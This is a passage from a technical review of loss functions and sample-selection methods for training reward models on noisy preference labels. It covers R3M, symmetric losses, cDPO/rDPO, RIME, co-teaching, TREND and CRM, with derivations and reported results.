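At the setting used in the theorem, R3M is thus ordinary logistic training with a limit on the size of the rewards. The theorem is useful because it shows that ordinary training can tolerate a small number of corrupted comparisons, but it does not show that R3M has any advantage over ordinary training. It also does not support the abstract's claim that R3M can identify outliers. The offset term in the bound is small because nearly all the true offsets are zero, so guessing zero for every comparison is already close on average.

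The proof allows λ to be slightly smaller than 1/n, which is a value that always suffices. The proof only requires λ to be at least as large as the steepest slope of the averaged loss with respect to any offset, measured at the true offsets. For an uncorrupted comparison, this condition becomes nλ ≥ 1 − σ(m) under the fitted reward. A per-comparison weight nλ of 0.1 would satisfy it only if the model gave every clean label a probability of at least 90%, which does not hold for Bradley–Terry data that compare two responses of nearly equal quality. Even a weight of 0.85, the highest that Bukharin and colleagues tried in their summarization experiments, requires every clean label to have a probability of at least 15%.

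Bukharin and colleagues kept both the theorem and the choice λ = 1/n in their NeurIPS 2024 version. R3M beat the logistic loss in most of their robot-control and language experiments, but those runs used a capped gradient, which the theorem does not cover.

### Symmetric losses and uniform flips

R3M reduces the imbalance between right and wrong labels without removing it. At a margin of 4, one wrong label offsets about 55 right ones under the logistic loss and between 5 and 6 under R3M with λ = 0.1. A symmetric loss makes the ratio exactly 1 at every margin. By definition, its values for a label and for the opposite label add up to a constant K:

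ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K for every m

If one term rises with the margin, the other must fall at the same rate, so flipping a label reverses the direction of its gradient without changing the size.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, consider three such losses for reward models:

- The sigmoid loss is 1 − σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. Here K = 1.
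- The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat outside that interval. Again K = 1.
- The unhinged loss is 1 − m, a straight line with no flat part. Here K = 2.

The sigmoid and ramp losses are also bounded, since neither can exceed 1. The unhinged loss is symmetric but has no bound in either direction.

Symmetry gives a short proof of noise tolerance, which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson published for classification in 2015. Suppose something reverses each label with the same probability ε, independently of everything else. A comparison whose correct label has margin m then has an expected loss of

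(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

Averaging over all comparisons gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) · clean risk + εK

where risk means the expected loss. For ε below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so whichever of two reward models has the lower risk on clean labels also has the lower risk on noisy ones. The best model is the same in both cases. Neither the loss nor the training procedure needs to know ε.

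The logistic loss differs in the same calculation because its values for the two labels add up to roughly |m| once the margin is large. Flips therefore add a term of about ε|m|, which penalizes large margins of either sign. If a model can fit every pair separately, this term shrinks its rewards without changing their order. A smaller model has to trade some pairs off against others, so the term can also change its ranking.

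The proof concerns expected losses, so it assumes unlimited data. With finite data, flips still make learning harder because they multiply the difference in risk between two reward models by 1 − 2ε, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. The number of comparisons needed to distinguish the two models therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues.

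### Flips that depend on position or content

Uniform flips are a strong assumption. Nishimori and colleagues try to relax it by letting the flip rate depend on the order of the two responses, with rate ε₁ when the first response is better and ε₂ when the second is. The rates would differ if, for example, tired annotators tended to click the response on the left.

Their argument rests on a property specific to comparisons. Exchanging the two responses and reversing the label leaves the margin unchanged, and therefore the loss as well. One can then imagine tossing a coin for every comparison and exchanging the responses on heads. The risk of every reward model stays the same, but the better response now comes first half the time. If it originally came first in a share π of the comparisons, the average flip rate for both positions becomes

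πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂

In the paper's example, π is 0.8, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.5, which gives an average flip rate of 10%. Nishimori and colleagues then apply the proof for uniform flips to this average.

The last step also requires the original order of the responses to be unrelated to their content, a condition missing from the lemma. For example, suppose a dataset always lists the longer response first, and the longer one is truly better in 60 of 100 comparisons. Annotators reverse 40% of the labels that should favour the first response and none of the others, so the longer response wins only 36 comparisons. A reward model that can use only length will therefore learn to prefer short responses, whichever symmetric loss it minimizes. If the order had been randomized before annotation, each label would have had a 20% chance of reversal, and the longer response would have won 56 comparisons on average.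 Randomizing the order after annotation, as in the proof, does not fix this because each pair keeps its own flip rate.

Both flip rates in this example are below one half, so the correct label is still the more likely one for any single pair. A more flexible model with features that distinguish the two kinds of pair could learn the right ranking from enough data. Flexibility does not help when some kind of comparison has a flip rate above one half, because the factor 1 − 2ε is then negative for those comparisons and minimizing the loss teaches the model the reverse of the true preference. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their noise model with an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. This annotator mislabels every comparison in which the older model's response is better, so the proof excludes their example.

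Many causes of wrong labels affect some comparisons more than others. *RE-PO*, a paper on alignment with noisy labels, lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and adversarial or low-effort feedback among these causes. Nishimori and colleagues leave content-dependent label flips to future work.

The proof also doesn't cover an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse, but a bounded loss still gives a weaker guarantee. Reversing one label changes its sigmoid loss by at most 1, so reversing a fraction ε of the labels changes any reward model's average loss by at most ε. A model that minimizes the average loss on the altered data therefore has an average loss on the clean data at most 2ε above the best possible. With 5% of labels reversed, the excess is at most 0.10. The logistic loss has no comparable limit, because a single reversal changes it by |m|.

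This guarantee covers the average over all comparisons, which an attacker may not care about. A model could be completely wrong on a topic that makes up 5% of the data and still satisfy the bound. Limiting the slope of the loss does not limit the other factor in the gradient, which attackers who also write the responses can make very large by pairing very different ones.

### A test with handwritten digits

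Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on an explicit reward model in a simple setting. They paired images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and used the digit itself as the true reward. They sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so an image of a 2 beat an image of a 1 with probability σ(1), or 73%. They then reversed between 0% and 40% of the labels uniformly at random. For each loss, they trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes through the data and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

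| Labels reversed | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| 20% | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| 30% | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 57.6 | 58.3 |

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is convex and not symmetric, and it did about as badly as the logistic loss. The ramp and sigmoid losses did far better when labels were flipped, by 12 to 13 percentage points at a flip rate of 20%, and slightly better with no added flips (the first row). Even in that row, Bradley–Terry randomness makes about 9% of the labels favour the smaller digit if all pairs of different digits are equally common.

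The gap probably has more to do with memorization than with the noise-tolerance proof. Under uniform flips, a flexible model with unlimited data would learn the right order with the logistic loss too. Here a network was trained on each of 10,000 labels 100 times, which is enough to memorize many of the wrong ones. The logistic loss makes this more likely because the gradient from a reversed label stays near its maximum until the network has fitted that label. Under the sigmoid loss, the gradient shrinks once training on the other data has pushed the margin far enough below zero, and under the ramp loss it becomes exactly zero.

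The results for the unhinged loss fit this explanation. It satisfies the symmetry condition exactly, but symmetry alone was not enough for good accuracy in this test. The unhinged loss was the worst of the five losses at flip rates of 0% and 10%, and only matched the logistic loss at 20%. It never reduces the gradient of any comparison, even those the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

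Even with the ramp loss, the score fell by more than 20 points between the first row and the last. The limited data would suggest such a drop, since 10,000 comparisons with a flip rate of 40% carry roughly as much information as 400 clean ones. The test is weak evidence about language reward models, because their errors depend on content and their networks start from extensive pretraining.

### What each loss ignores

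The gradients show which comparisons most affect training under each loss. The last column of the table gives the margin that each loss fits to a pair of responses with seven labels for one and three for the other.

| Loss | Gradient at m = −3 | At m = 0 | At m = 3 | Margin for 7 labels against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.11 |
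| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Grows without limit |
| Ramp | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Any value from 1 upwards |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | Grows without limit |

The logistic loss gives a negligible gradient only to comparisons that the model has already learned. R3M with λ = 0.1 gives a close pair the same gradient as one that the model gets badly wrong, so it still corrects large errors but doesn't weight them more heavily. The sigmoid loss gives its largest gradients to close pairs. A comparison at a margin of −3 gets the same small gradient as one at 3, so a label that the model strongly contradicts has no more influence than one it has already learned. This is desirable if the label is wrong, but it also reduces the influence of hard comparisons at the same margin, which are correctly labeled and from which the model has the most to learn.

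Training usually starts with margins near zero, where the gradient of the sigmoid loss is about half that of the logistic loss. Few comparisons start in the flat region of the sigmoid loss at large negative margins. Those that move there during training are contradicted by the rest of the data, either because their labels are wrong or because they are correct labels for something unusual. How far below zero the flat region begins depends on the reward scale. Multiplying all margins by 10 before applying the sigmoid loss would put a comparison with a margin of −0.5 deep in the flat region.

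The symmetric losses also discard information about the scale of the rewards. If seven labels favor one response and three favor the other, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin for the majority's choice grows, and the same is true of a 51 to 49 split. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that no symmetric loss recovers the size of the rewards. They prove that the order of the rewards is enough for a policy to improve on its starting point, though such improvement is a modest requirement.

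Flat regions make bounded losses harder to optimize. If a model trains on a single comparison and the margin rises at a speed equal to the size of the gradient, going from −3 to 0 takes about 4 units of time under the logistic loss, 26 under the sigmoid loss and exactly 30 under R3M with λ = 0.1. Starting from −6, the times are about 7, 415 and 60. A larger learning rate can compensate for R3M's constant slowness, but not in the same way for the sigmoid loss, because its delay grows exponentially with how far below 0 the margin starts. Under the ramp loss, a comparison with a margin below −1 has no gradient and can regain one only if updates from other comparisons happen to raise its margin.

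The flat regions are unavoidable in a bounded loss. A non-constant convex function rises without limit in at least one direction, so a useful bounded loss cannot be convex. The only convex symmetric losses are straight lines, such as the unhinged loss, because the symmetry condition ℓ(−m) = K − ℓ(m) makes any convex loss concave as well.

Without convexity, training can stop at a poor solution even when the reward is linear. Suppose the reward has a single weight θ. Three ordinary comparisons have margin θ, and a fourth, with an unusually large difference in features, has margin −10θ. As θ grows, the total sigmoid loss approaches 1, because the model fits the three ordinary comparisons and misranks only the fourth. But gradient descent from θ = 0 makes θ negative, because the fourth comparison's gradient there is ten times as large as that of each of the others. It stops at about θ = −0.24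 with a total loss of 1.76 and never reaches the better solution at large θ. The logistic loss also leads to a slightly negative θ, but that is its global minimum. R3M's capped loss is convex in the margin, so with a linear reward it has no poor local minima.

One compromise is to combine the two kinds of loss. *ROPO* (2024), for example, adds a sigmoid term to the logistic loss for DPO.

### Correcting the logistic loss for a known flip rate

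If the flip rate ε is known, another option is to keep the logistic loss and adjust it. Two adjustments from research on DPO depend only on the margin, so they apply equally to a reward model. Write ℓ(m) for the logistic loss. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023:

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

Label smoothing gives weight 1 − ε to the observed label and ε to the opposite one, rather than treating the observed label as certain. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for RLHF with this loss and got better results on noisy data than with the ordinary loss.

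Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the second term and rescales:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Its purpose is to match the clean loss on average. A comparison whose correct label has margin m appears with that margin with probability 1 − ε and with margin −m with probability ε. Averaging the rDPO loss over these two cases cancels every term in ℓ(−m) and leaves

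ℓ(m) · [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m)

because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The same correction explains why symmetric losses need no flip rate. Applied to a symmetric loss, it gives (ℓ(m) − εK)/(1 − 2ε), which is the original loss shifted and rescaled.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, and this makes the difference between the two adjustments easy to see:

- cDPO: ℓ(m) + εm
- rDPO: ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

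cDPO adds a charge for large margins and rDPO adds a reward for them. The appendix of Nishimori and colleagues misprints both losses, exchanging the weights in cDPO and replacing the minus sign in rDPO with a plus, which would turn rDPO into a rescaled cDPO. The cDPO formula is clearly a slip in the text. With no flips it would train the policy against every label, yet their cDPO results on clean data match ordinary DPO.

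Chowdhury and colleagues also consider a third possibility, the exact likelihood of the observed label when flips occur at rate ε:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m))]

They derive cDPO as an upper bound on this loss. With ε = 0.2, the three losses compare as follows.

| Loss, ε = 0.2 | Gradient at m = −3 | At m = 0 | At m = 3 | Margin for 7 labels against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.49 |
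| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

A negative gradient means that training on the comparison lowers the margin in favor of the response its label prefers. Under cDPO this happens once the margin exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 here, so the model never becomes very confident. This prevents overfitting to individual labels, but it also shrinks the reward scale, which flipped labels have already shrunk. The flips change the observed split from 9 to 1 to 7 to 3, and smoothing then treats it as 6.2 to 3.8.

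rDPO moves the margin in the right direction, yet it does not limit the influence of contradicted comparisons. Their gradient is larger than under the logistic loss. The correction works by also giving a substantial gradient to comparisons that the model has already learned, so that correct labels can hold their ground. At a margin of 4, one wrong label offsets fewer than four right ones, compared with 55 under the logistic loss.

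The exact likelihood is the only bounded loss of the three. It cannot exceed −log ε, which is 1.61 for ε = 0.2, and its gradient fades for strongly contradicted labels, much as the sigmoid loss's does. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that it does not equal the clean loss on average, but with a flexible model and plenty of data, it is still minimized at the true margins, because only those give the observed labels their actual probabilities. Unlike the sigmoid loss, it also recovers the reward scale. However, it is not convex, and it requires the flip rate as an input.

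All three losses require a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation. Overestimating ε is particularly harmful to rDPO. For a pair whose observed share of labels for A is q, rDPO fits a corrected share of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If nine out of ten labels favour A and ε is set to 0.2, the corrected share is 117%. No finite margin can match that, so the margin keeps growing throughout training.

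The rDPO loss is right on average but can be inaccurate on a limited sample. The variance that Chowdhury and colleagues calculate implies that the loss of a single comparison has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m| / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate and m is the margin. For a margin of 3, the standard deviation is 2.0 at a flip rate of 20% and 7.3 at 40%, while the clean loss that rDPO estimates is only 0.05.

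The most serious problem with rDPO is that its loss has no lower bound. For a large positive margin, ℓ(m) is almost zero and the loss is close to −εm/(1 − 2ε), which keeps falling as m increases. With ε = 0.2, the loss is about −2 at a margin of 6 and −20 at a margin of 60. When a pair has many labels, the minority labels normally prevent this. But preference datasets often have just one label per pair, so a large network can memorize every label, including the wrong ones, and lower the loss indefinitely by widening all the margins. The loss is still correct on average over possible flips, but the network trains on only one outcome of each flip. Developers therefore have to keep the margins finite in some other way, such as penalizing large rewards or stopping training early.

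## Small-loss selection and co-teaching

Small-loss selection ranks comparisons by loss while the reward model is still learning. At each training step, it computes the loss of every comparison in the current batch and updates the model only on those with the lowest losses. Trimming instead ranks comparisons after a full refit, when a large network may already have memorized the wrong labels.

### Why wrong labels take longer to learn

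Suppose 100 comparisons each pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and 20 of their labels are flipped at random. At the start, every margin is zero and every gradient has size 0.5. The 80 correct labels push the shared margin up and the 20 flipped ones push it down, so on balance it rises. When it reaches 1, each correct label has a loss of 0.31 and each flipped label a loss of 1.31. To fit the flipped labels as well, the network has to learn something peculiar to each of those 20 comparisons, such as an unusual word, and each such detail gets its gradient from only one comparison. Networks therefore tend to learn the common pattern first. If training continues long enough, they learn the exceptions too, and all 100 losses approach zero.

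Image classifiers show both phases. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) gave random labels to half the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 84.9% of the test images correctly at its best and 55.2% at the end of training.

Reward models built on language models usually train for only one or two epochs, which leaves less time for memorization. During the first epoch, the loss on a comparison measures how well the model predicts a label it has never trained on, which is more informative than the loss on a label it may have memorized.

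### When correct labels have the smaller loss

Gui and colleagues also proved a condition under which the ranking is right. They consider classification with several classes, where each input has one true class and a label of class i turns into class j with a probability Tᵢⱼ that depends only on the two classes. A network that minimizes the expected loss on such data predicts the frequencies of the noisy labels, so it gives label j a probability of Tᵢⱼ on every input whose true class is i. Among the examples labelled j, the correctly labelled ones therefore have a loss of −log Tⱼⱼ, and the mislabelled ones from class i have a loss of −log Tᵢⱼ.

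The correct examples have the smaller loss if Tⱼⱼ is larger than every other entry in column j of the matrix T. The full condition also requires Tⱼⱼ to be the largest entry in its row, which ensures that the network's most probable class is the true one.

A comparison has only two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", so the condition reduces to a flip rate below one half for each. With a uniform flip rate ε, a correct label has a loss of −log(1 − ε) and a flipped one has a loss of −log ε. These losses are 0.22 and 1.61 at a flip rate of 20%, but 0.51 and 0.92 at 40%. A second theorem allows the network's predicted probabilities to be off by up to half the difference between Tⱼⱼ and Tᵢⱼ. This tolerance is 0.3 at a flip rate of 20% and only 0.1 at 40%, so under heavy noise the network must learn more accurate probabilities from the same data.

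Gui and colleagues deliberately violated the condition by moving 50% or 60% of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the next class. Mislabeled examples could then have lower losses than correctly labeled ones. They also trained networks on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a training set with 40% uniform noise. With more data, the gap between the losses of correctly labeled and mislabeled examples widened, and the selected examples contained fewer errors.

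Real preference data depart from the theorem's assumptions. Many comparisons have no single true label because the two responses are nearly equal. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and a reward model has learned the label frequencies exactly. On a pair where 95% of careful annotators would prefer A, a label for A has a loss of 0.26 and a label for B has a loss of 1.47. On a pair where 55% would prefer A, the losses are 0.63 and 0.76. Small-loss selection therefore removes surprising labels on clear pairs first, then begins removing close pairs, whichever response their labels favour.

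The flip rate can also depend on content. Suppose tired annotators choose the longer response in 70% of the cases where the shorter one is better. On those pairs, a model that has learned this habit assigns a loss of 0.36 to the wrong labels and 1.20 to the correct ones, so small-loss selection keeps the wrong labels and discards the correct ones.

A correct label can also have a high loss because the model has seen few similar examples. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrated this with a version of the MNIST digits in which some classes were rare. The network learned the common digits first and had large losses on clean examples of the rare ones, so small-loss selection left those examples out of training.

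### RIME: one model, two thresholds

Small-loss selection does not need a second model. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses it with a single reward model, which is a small ensemble, to train simulated robots from noisy preferences. Each comparison is between two 50-step clips of the robot's behaviour, and a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Training alternates between collecting labels on new clips, updating the reward model and updating the robot's policy. RIME adds its selection rule to PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm of this type that trains on every label.

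Whenever the reward model updates, RIME sorts all the comparisons collected so far into three groups by their current loss:

- It trusts a label if the loss is below a lower threshold that changes during training.
- It reverses a label if the loss is above 3 ln 10, or 6.91, which means that the model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand.
- It leaves out everything in between.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If every correct comparison has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ). Reversing such a label leaves it with a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so every flipped comparison has a loss of at least

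−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, for example, flipped comparisons have losses of at least 2.35. The threshold that RIME uses is

−ln ρ + αρ + β·s

where α is 0.5, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the rule more lenient early on. The robot's behaviour keeps changing, so new clips can have high losses because they are unfamiliar rather than mislabelled.

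This argument separates correct from flipped comparisons only if ρ is below ln 2, or 0.69. Every correct comparison must then have a positive margin, which excludes the hard comparisons that the model ranks wrongly. Observing ρ would also require knowing which labels are correct, so RIME instead uses the highest loss among the comparisons it accepted in the previous update. This value starts at infinity, so the first update accepts every label. If a later update accepts a comparison with a loss of 2, the first two terms of the threshold fall to 0.31. Without the lenient term, RIME would then accept only labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 74%.

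Selection by an untrained model is unreliable, so Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, gives the reward model a warm start. Before any labels arrive, PEBBLE lets the robot explore with an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains its reward model to predict this artificial reward. RIME can then keep the network that estimates future rewards, whereas PEBBLE resets it when the first labels arrive. The artificial reward is a poor guide to which clip performs the task better, so much of the benefit probably comes from the smoother transition rather than from better detection of wrong labels.

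### What RIME achieved in robot control

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE on six tasks, at five error rates up to 30%. A script labelled the clips by their true total reward and then reversed some labels at random. Averaged over the error rates, RIME pressed a button in 85.7% of attempts, compared with 50.1% for PEBBLE, and swept a ball into a hole in 52.0%, compared with 19.1%. It also did better on a hammering task and with two of the three walking or running robots. On the third, Cheetah, the two methods earned nearly equal rewards of 602 and 605 points.

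They also added other robust methods to PEBBLE at an error rate of 30%. One is the mean absolute error, which for comparisons is the sigmoid loss up to a constant factor. Another drops the comparisons with the highest loss, and the share it drops grows to 30% during training. The first two columns of results give total reward, and the last two give the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
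|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| Dropping a fixed final share | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

RIME did best on all four tasks, but its thresholds do not seem to explain its lead over simple dropping. Without the warm start, RIME scored 457 on Walker and 64.7% on Button Press, less than simple dropping from the same starting point. The differences are smaller than the standard deviations across runs, so the thresholds may be no worse, but there is no sign that they are better. Simple dropping did have an advantage, because the final share of comparisons it dropped matched the true error rate.

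The warm start matters most when labels are scarce. On Walker with 10% of labels wrong, using the thresholds without a warm start gave a score of 688, compared with 749 for plain PEBBLE and 909 for the full RIME method. Extra labels also help. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME's success rate on Button Press rose from 38.8% with 10,000 labels to 80.0% with 20,000.

These tests suit small-loss selection well because the script always preferred the clip with the higher true reward before any labels were flipped. A good enough reward model could therefore predict every correct label, so only wrong labels would contradict its predictions. In one small experiment, five students with no background in robotics replaced the script and gave 100 labels for a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function designed by experts, but RIME learned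 to perform consecutive backflips from them and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### How selection reinforces a model's own mistakes

Small-loss selection tends to keep comparisons whose labels match the model's current predictions, which can amplify a weak tendency in the data. Suppose that 60 of 100 labels favour the longer response and 40 the shorter, and that the reward model can distinguish the responses only by length. Ordinary training gives the longer response a margin of ln(60/40), or 0.41. The 30 comparisons with the highest loss then all favour the shorter response. Dropping them leaves 60 labels against 10, and training on these raises the margin to ln(60/10), or 1.79.

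The same mechanism can entrench a rule that contradicts most of the labels, because the model keeps excluding the comparisons that could correct it. The earlier trimming example, with six labels for A and four for B, illustrates this. Early mistakes are therefore especially harmful, which is consistent with RIME's poor results on Walker without a warm start.

Xia and colleagues proposed a way to bring excluded examples back into training. They rank each example by a robust average of its recent losses, minus a bonus that is larger for examples the network has rarely selected, so an excluded example eventually ranks low enough to be selected. If its label is correct, its loss should fall after a few updates, faster than it would with a wrong label, and the network will keep selecting it. Gui and colleagues likewise rank examples by their average loss over training, because the loss from a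 single pass fluctuates a lot. Both methods were designed for image classifiers trained on each example many times, but a language reward model trained for one or two passes has few losses to average.

### Co-teaching step by step

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced for image classification in 2018, uses a second model to break this loop. It trains two networks with different random starting weights. For each batch:

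1. Both networks compute their own loss for every example.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch with the lowest loss under its own predictions.
3. The first network takes a gradient step on the examples selected by the second.
4. The second takes a gradient step on the examples selected by the first.

The share R of examples kept starts near 1 and falls linearly to 1 − τ over a set number of passes, where τ is usually an estimate of the corruption rate. R starts high because, early in training, the networks need all the data and have not yet memorized wrong labels.

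The exchange changes which comparisons each network trains on, but not how many of them are mislabeled. If a batch has 100 comparisons, 20 of them mislabeled, and each network selects 75 correctly labeled comparisons and 5 mislabeled ones, then each trains on 5 wrong labels with or without the exchange. Under self-selection, a network trains only on comparisons where its loss is already low. If the two networks make independent mistakes, the exchange gives each of them about 4.7 correctly labeled comparisons that it would have rejected. These have high losses and large gradients, so they can correct the network's errors. Each network also receives about 3.8 mislabeled comparisons that it would have rejected, and their gradients are large as well.

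The balance gets worse with more noise. If 40 of the labels are wrong and each network selects 55 correct and 15 wrong comparisons, each receives about 4.6 correct and 9.4 wrong comparisons that it would have rejected. The exchange can still help when flips are random, because the correct comparisons support a common pattern and the wrong ones mostly do not. If the networks make exactly the same mistakes, they select the same comparisons, and co-teaching becomes self-selection with twice the computation.

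### TREND: three models and a few demonstrations

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extends the exchange to three reward models for robot control. Each model selects the 60% of comparisons with the lowest loss and passes them to the next model, with the third passing its selection to the first. Different starting weights and data orders keep the models from becoming too similar. TREND needs no more reward models than PEBBLE and RIME, which also train three but average their predictions instead of exchanging selections.

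TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The robot's policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. During later training, the demonstrations still make up part of each policy batch, starting at 50% and falling to 25%. A policy that can already do part of the task produces clips that are more informative to compare, though the demonstrations do not correct any preference labels. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reward modelling.

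Huang and colleagues tested three manipulation tasks with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped, using five random seeds. TREND succeeded in about 80% or more of attempts, even with 40% of labels flipped, and did better than PEBBLE and RIME given the same demonstrations. On the button task with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely, while the three-way exchange alone succeeded in about 40% of attempts. Adding a single demonstration to the exchange raised its success rate to about 90%. PEBBLE with a demonstration succeeded in some attempts but did not do well.

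On the hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, models that trained on their own low-loss comparisons did better than PEBBLE but worse than models that exchanged them. About 80% of the comparisons in TREND's updates had correct labels, compared with 60% in the whole dataset. Since TREND keeps 60 of every 100 comparisons, it kept about 48 of the 60 correctly labeled ones and 12 of the 40 mislabeled ones.

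The most realistic test used labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, a vision-language model that compared images of the two clips. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, and these errors presumably depended on what the images showed. TREND succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while a method without selection succeeded in about 20% with no demonstrations and 40% with one. TREND uses two demonstrations by default on this task, so the extra one may account for part of the difference. On the other two tasks, up to 50% of the labels were wrong and both methods struggled, since no selection rule can recover a preference from labels that are right only half the time.

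### Collaborative Reward Modeling

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, applied co-teaching to explicit language reward models. Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), trains two reward models, both starting from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In each batch, each model selects the fraction 1 − η of comparisons with the lowest logistic loss, and the other model trains on them. This fraction stays fixed throughout training, unlike R in the original co-teaching. They set η to 0.2 for the original labels and for 20% flips, and to 0.3 for 40% flips. With their batch size of 64 and η = 0.3, each model selects about 45 comparisons for the other.

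CRM also reorders the data at the start of each pass. One of the two models scores every comparison, and CRM sorts them from the largest margin to the smallest, so both models train on the easy ones first. Zhang and colleagues argue that early judgments already reflect the noise in the data, so models that exchange selections can pass errors to each other. In their view, the ordering keeps the two models at a similar level before they reach the difficult and noisy comparisons.

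Sorting the batches by margin can limit what the selection filters out. The logistic loss depends only on the margin, so sorting by margin is the same as sorting by loss. If the batches follow the sorted order strictly, the last ones consist almost entirely of labels that the sorting model contradicts. Suppose 40% of labels are flipped and the sorting is perfect. The last 40% of batches then contain only wrong labels, but CRM still trains on 70% of each, and it discards 30% of every batch that contains only correct labels. The filter can thus act only on differences within a batch, which arise because the two models disagree and because both change during the pass.

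Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models for two passes. The ordering in the first pass probably means little, because a new reward model's scores are close to arbitrary. The ordering in the second pass can help even without a filter. If the learning rate falls during training, as is common, the suspicious comparisons come when each update has less effect.

### How accurate CRM's reward models are

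Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets: HH-RLHF (human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback, and Skywork-Reward (80,000 curated comparisons). They trained on each dataset with its original labels and with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each reward model ranked correctly, with ordinary training before the arrow and CRM after it.

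| Training data and test | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, own test set | 68.1 → 72.4 | 66.5 → 70.4 | 60.0 → 61.1 |
| HH-RLHF, RewardBench | 66.5 → 77.6 | 65.8 → 76.2 | 64.4 → 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback, own test set | 72.6 → 73.6 | 67.3 → 71.7 | 62.6 → 64.1 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 71.8 → 74.6 | 70.2 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.9 → 86.2 | 69.4 → 78.8 | 60.6 → 69.4 |

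CRM did better than ordinary training in every cell. The 66.5 for UltraFeedback with 40% flips is probably a copying error, because that model's scores in all four RewardBench categories are identical to the scores of the HH-RLHF model with no added flips.

The Skywork results are the best evidence that CRM reduces the damage from flipped labels. CRM's advantage there is 2.3 points with the original labels, 9.4 with 20% of labels flipped and 8.8 with 40% flipped. With HH-RLHF, its advantage on RewardBench is about 10 or 11 points at every noise level, so most of it cannot come from removing the added flips. HH-RLHF already contains many doubtful labels, which may explain some of the advantage. RewardBench is also a poor measure of the damage here, because flipping 40% of the HH-RLHF labels lowered the score of ordinary training by only 2.1 points on RewardBench but by 8.1 points on HH-RLHF's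 own test set, where CRM recovered only 1.1 points.

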